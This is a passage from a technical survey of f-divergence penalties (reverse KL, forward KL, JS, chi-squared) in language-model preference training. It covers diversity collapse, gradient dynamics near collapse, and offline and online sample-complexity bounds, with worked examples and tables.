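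The experiment is small enough to calculate exactly. There are three possible tokens and 27 sequences of length three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes nine correct. In the reference, each token can depend on all earlier ones, and about 35% of its output is correct. The policy is a bigram model, meaning that each token depends only on the one before, so the last token cannot depend directly on the first. Starting as close to the reference as a bigram model can, gradient ascent with different values of β gave these results:

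| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000: 37% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000: 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000: 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000: 99.6% |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. At small β, the policy became almost perfectly accurate, but it stopped producing eight of the nine correct sequences. Its total variation distance from the filtered model was 0.67, although another bigram policy came within 0.37.

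Dymetman attributes this to the policy's limited form, but that explains only part of it. A bigram model can produce 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions by always repeating the previous token. Mixing them in their reference proportions is just as accurate as producing 000 alone and has a lower KL from the reference, so it scores higher at every positive β. The limited form explains the loss of six correct sequences, but the final collapse from three to one happens because gradient ascent fails to find the best available policy.

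A related result supports this reading. Dymetman repeated the experiment with a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly, and gradient training still collapsed at small β. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

Dymetman recommends minimizing forward KL or an alpha-divergence to the filtered model instead. In the experiment, the bigram policy with the lowest forward KL from this target avoided collapse, but only 39% of its output was correct, barely more than the reference's. A forward KL penalty toward the reference does not provide the same remedy, because the reward would still outweigh the penalty at small β.

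### Training that stops short of the optimum

Real training takes a limited number of noisy steps, so results about the best policy are not enough to predict how training behaves. Two penalties with the same optimum can have different effects when the policy drifts away from that optimum.

In the task of choosing 1 or 2, suppose the reference gives each answer half the time, both earn the same reward, and the policy has one adjustable score (logit) per answer. Every smooth penalty then has the same optimum, 50% each. The table shows, in multiples of β, how strongly each penalty pushes up the score of answer 2 after it has become rare by chance. JS is again doubled.

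| Probability of answer 2 | Reverse KL | JS | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.499 |

As the answer's probability approaches zero, the pull toward the reference fades under reverse KL and JS but approaches β/2 under forward KL. A policy trained with forward KL can therefore recover from a near-collapse that would be almost permanent under reverse KL, even though the best policy is the same under both penalties.

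Recovering a lost answer also depends on whether the samples come from the policy or the reference. If an answer's probability has fallen from 50% to 0.1%, a batch of 100 responses from the policy contains it only about one time in ten, while 100 responses from the reference contain it about 50 times. A forward KL penalty estimated from the policy's own responses would have the correct effect on average, but through rare, very large updates. In GX-Chen and colleagues' version of the task, ordinary training with a forward KL penalty also produced less diverse responses than training with MARA. DPH-RL instead computes its forward KL penalty on stored answers from the original model, so the penalty keeps acting on correct answers that the policy has stopped producing.

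## Data coverage and exploration under f-divergence penalties

The closed-form solutions assume the true rewards are known, but in practice they have to be estimated from a limited number of scored or compared responses. The penalty determines how much an estimation error changes the policy. The statistical guarantees are strongest for chi-squared penalties, weaker for reverse KL and weakest for JS and forward KL.

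### Sub-optimality, coverage and regret

The theory mostly treats preference training as a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a prompt, gives one complete response and receives a reward. A policy's sub-optimality is the gap between its penalized objective and the highest value of that objective any policy can reach. An algorithm reaches error ε when its policy's sub-optimality is at most ε.

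In the offline setting, the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset, usually sampled from the reference policy. Coverage describes how well this dataset includes the responses that the best policy gives. One measure, C, is the best policy's largest density ratio u. If C = 100, the best policy gives some response 100 times as often as it appears in the data. A much stricter condition limits this ratio for every policy the algorithm might consider.

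In the online setting, the algorithm collects new feedback in each round. Its regret is the total sub-optimality of the policies it used over T rounds. If regret grows like log T, the average sub-optimality per round shrinks like (log T)/T.

### From reward errors to policy errors

Averaging n noisy scores leaves an error of about 1/√n. Without a penalty, an error of that size can make the policy pick the wrong response and lose a similar amount of reward, so keeping the loss below ε takes about 1/ε² samples. A smooth penalty gives the objective a rounded peak, so a small reward error moves the policy only slightly off the peak. The resulting loss in the objective grows with the square of the error, so about 1/ε samples are enough.

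The curvature of f determines the constant. When the reward errors are small,

sub-optimality ≈ (V/2β) × variance of the reward errors,

where the variance weights each response by v = π_ref/f''(u), and V is the sum of these weights. The weight is π_ref for chi-squared (with generator ½(u − 1)²), π for reverse KL and uπ for forward KL. A response's estimated reward has a squared error of about 1/(nπ_ref), because the response appears about nπ_ref times in the data. Multiplying by v cancels π_ref, so each response contributes at most an amount proportional to 1/f''(u). This is 1 for chi-squared, u for reverse KL, u(1 + u) for JS and u² for forward KL.

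For example, suppose a prompt has one wrong answer with a reference probability of 98% and two right answers with 1% each. The true reward is 0 for the wrong answer and 1 for each right answer, and each observed score has noise with variance 1. For each penalty, β is set so that the best policy puts 25% on each right answer. The table shows how much more likely one right answer becomes than the other if its reward is overestimated by 0.01, and how many samples are needed to keep the typical imbalance to about 10%.

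| Penalty | β | Imbalance from an error of 0.01 | Samples for 10% imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared (halved) | 0.041 | 1.01 times | 19,000 |
| Reverse KL | 0.26 | 1.04 times | 300,000 |
| JS | 0.96 | 1.31 times | 15 million |
| Forward KL | 0.52 | 1.59 times | 46 million |

Forward KL is therefore the worst of the four at keeping equally good answers balanced when a noisy reward model scores them. This problem does not arise when a program checks the answers, because all correct answers then get exactly the same reward.

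### Offline guarantees

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, 2025) proved that learning with a reverse KL penalty takes about 1/ε samples if the data cover the best policy. Earlier analyses either needed 1/ε² samples or required the data to cover every policy. Their pessimistic algorithm lowers each estimated reward by an amount that reflects the estimate's uncertainty, so that it does not favor a rarely seen response whose reward was overestimated by chance.

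Pessimism also explains why the data need to cover only one policy. The learned policy's sub-optimality is at most 1/β times the average squared reward error under some policy between it and the best one. If every reward estimate is too low, moving from the best policy toward the learned one shifts probability away from the responses with the largest errors. Among these policies, the average squared error is therefore highest under the best one, which the data cover by assumption. A matching lower bound shows that the number of samples must grow in proportion to C in the worst case.

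The coverage condition is not needed if f is strongly convex, meaning that f''(u) never falls below some positive number a. The algorithm then needs no pessimism, and about 1/(aβε) samples, times a term for the complexity of the reward model, are enough. Zhao and colleagues explain that such a penalty keeps both the best policy and the learned one close to the reference. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy's density ratio cannot exceed 1 + 1/(aβ). At β = 0.1, the ratio is at most 11 under the halved chi-squared penalty and at most e^10, or about 22,000, under reverse KL. Forward KL has no limit that depends on β alone.

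Few of the common penalties qualify:

| Penalty | f''(u) | As u → ∞ | Strongly convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, (u − 1)² | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| χPO's mixture, ½(u − 1)² + u log u | 1 + 1/u | 1 | Yes |
| Reverse KL | 1/u | 0 | No |
| Alpha, 0 < α < 1 | u^(−1−α) | 0 | No |
| JS | 1/(u(1 + u)) | 0 | No |
| Forward KL | 1/u² | 0 | No |

In simulations, sub-optimality fell roughly as 1/n under both reverse KL and chi-squared, where n is the number of samples. A reference policy with worse coverage raised sub-optimality under reverse KL but made little difference under chi-squared once there were enough samples. A test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, gave similar results, although the effect of coverage under reverse KL also shrank as the sample grew.

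The 1/ε rate applies only when the penalty is strong enough for the amount of data. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) analyzed reverse KL with S prompts and A responses in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they found that the worst-case error is about √(SAC/n) until the number of samples n reaches SAC/β², and about SAC/(βn) after that. With one prompt, ten responses and C = 5, the faster rate begins at around 5,000 samples for β = 0.1 but only at 50 million for β = 0.001.

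### Forward KL and unseen responses

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows that forward KL can also reach the 1/ε rate when the data cover only the best policy. For problems with a finite list of responses, the upper bound is about SAC²/(βε). The contribution of u² per response would suggest the factor C². The lower bound, SA/(βε), uses a uniform reference policy and leaves open whether that factor is necessary.

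The proof for reverse KL does not work for forward KL because the errors have an extra weight of u, so the average squared error need not be highest under the best policy, even with pessimistic estimates. The new proof combines pessimism with a property of the logarithm, and the paper warns that this argument may fail for other generators.

Forward KL puts only a finite penalty on responses that the reference never gives, as it does on very rare ones, whereas reverse KL's penalty on responses the reference never gives is infinite. If one such response has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, the best policy under forward KL at β = 0.1 gives that response 90% of the time. If its reward is actually 0, the best policy never gives it. The dataset is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine which policy is right without assuming something about how rewards generalize.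 Restricting the policy to responses that the reference can give solves this in principle, but a language model gives every response some probability, and most responses are too rare to appear in any dataset, so the problem remains in practice.

### Online learning with an optimistic bonus

Wu and colleagues studied online learning for the divergences that satisfy the f-DPO condition. In each round, their first algorithm does the following:

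1. It samples one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, and a judge picks the better one.
2. It refits the reward function to all comparisons so far.
3. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses about which the past comparisons say little.
4. It computes the exact best policy for the resulting rewards.

The bonus makes the algorithm optimistic, the opposite of the offline approach. If an uncertain response turns out to be bad, the algorithm learns this from the next comparisons. Under optimism, the reward errors that matter are also those on the current policy's own responses, which are the responses the algorithm collects data on.

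The regret is at most proportional to

(K/β) × d × log(NT),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, K depends on f, and d, the eluder dimension, measures how often new comparisons can still be surprising after many earlier ones. Wu and colleagues describe this as logarithmic regret. For rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, d itself grows like log T, so the bound grows like (log T)².

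### The constant that depends on f

The paper defines K as the largest value of h'/h, where h is the inverse of f'. Since h returns the density ratio u, and the derivative of an inverse function is one over the derivative of the original, h' = 1/f''(u). Therefore

K = the largest value of 1/(u f''(u)).

The reciprocal of the weight u f''(u) in the f-DPO gradient measures how strongly a reward error changes a response's log-probability, compared with reverse KL at the same β.

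| Generator | 1/(u f''(u)) | u = 1 | u = 10 | u = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| JS | 1 + u | 2 | 11 | 1,001 |
| Alpha, α = 1/2 | u^α | 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Forward KL | u | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| u log u + (u − 1)² | 1/(1 + 2u) | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| u log u − log u | u/(1 + u) | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.999 |

The maximum is over all prompts, responses and candidate reward functions, so K depends on the largest ratio that any of the corresponding best policies reaches. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million response overrated by 1 at β = 0.1, forward KL gave the response a probability of 90%. Its ratio is then 900,000, and K is at least that large if the candidates include that reward function. Under JS, K is about a million. The regret bound still grows slowly with T, but for a language model it could exceed any realistic total loss. The bound is too weak to rule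 out slow learning under JS or forward KL, though it doesn't prove that either learns slowly.

### Exploring where the policy is sensitive

Computing the bonus requires a difficult optimization in every round. The second algorithm avoids this optimization by sampling responses in proportion to π_ref/f''(u), the same weights v that determine how much each reward error matters. Wu and colleagues call this derivative-based exploration because 1/f''(u) is the derivative h'.

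Under reverse KL, these weights equal the policy's own probabilities. Under forward KL, they favor responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference. In the three-response example from the f-DPO section, the forward KL policy gives the best response a probability of 45%, but derivative-based exploration samples it 84% of the time. The chi-squared mixture in the table, u log u + (u − 1)², instead favors responses whose probability has not risen much.

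The algorithm sometimes draws one response from a version of this distribution tilted toward high estimated reward and the other from a version tilted toward low estimated reward. Wu and colleagues introduce this mixture for cases where a poor early estimate makes h' almost zero for a response that is worth exploring. The mixture also samples pairs with predictable outcomes more often, which compensates for how little information each such comparison provides. With rewards between 0 and 1, this correction is at most 27%.

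The guarantee is a sub-optimality of about 1/T as T goes to infinity, with no bound on the regret accumulated during learning. It depends on a constant M, which uses the average of 1/(u f''(u)) under the policy instead of the maximum. Under forward KL, M is 1 plus the largest chi-squared divergence that an optimal policy reaches, so it also becomes very large when such a policy puts most of its probability on a response that is rare under the reference policy.

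The simulations had ten responses and a linear reward with 25 parameters. Derivative-based exploration did better than the optimistic bonus, and sampling from the current policy was competitive, since a penalized policy is random enough to explore by itself. Sub-optimality was lower under the last two generators in the table than under reverse KL, as expected from their smaller constants. But these generators are also stronger penalties at equal β, because f''(1) is 3 for the first and 2 for the second, compared with 1 for reverse KL. The experiments did not include JS or forward KL, whose constants are the most worrying.

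### What the assumptions leave out

The online analysis assumes a finite set of N candidate reward functions that includes the true one. The offline papers allow infinite sets but measure their size in a similar way. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, log N can be as high as 78 billion, which makes the bounds useless for estimating how much data to collect. This count overstates the difficulty, because many parameter settings produce nearly the same rewards, but the theory has no practical replacement. If no candidate matches human preferences, more data will not remove the resulting error.

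The algorithms also compute the best policy exactly, which usually means listing every response to find λ(x). The bounds are in terms of sample counts and don't account for gradient noise, limited model capacity or interference between prompts, all of which affected the experiments on language models.

Sub-optimality is measured on the penalized objective, so a small value does not imply a high reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a reverse KL penalty at β = 10, the untrained reference policy is already within 0.0125 of the optimum. A strong penalty makes the learning problem easier partly because the reference policy starts closer to the optimum. The bounds also compare each policy with the best one for its own penalty, so they cannot show which divergence would produce the most useful model from a given dataset.
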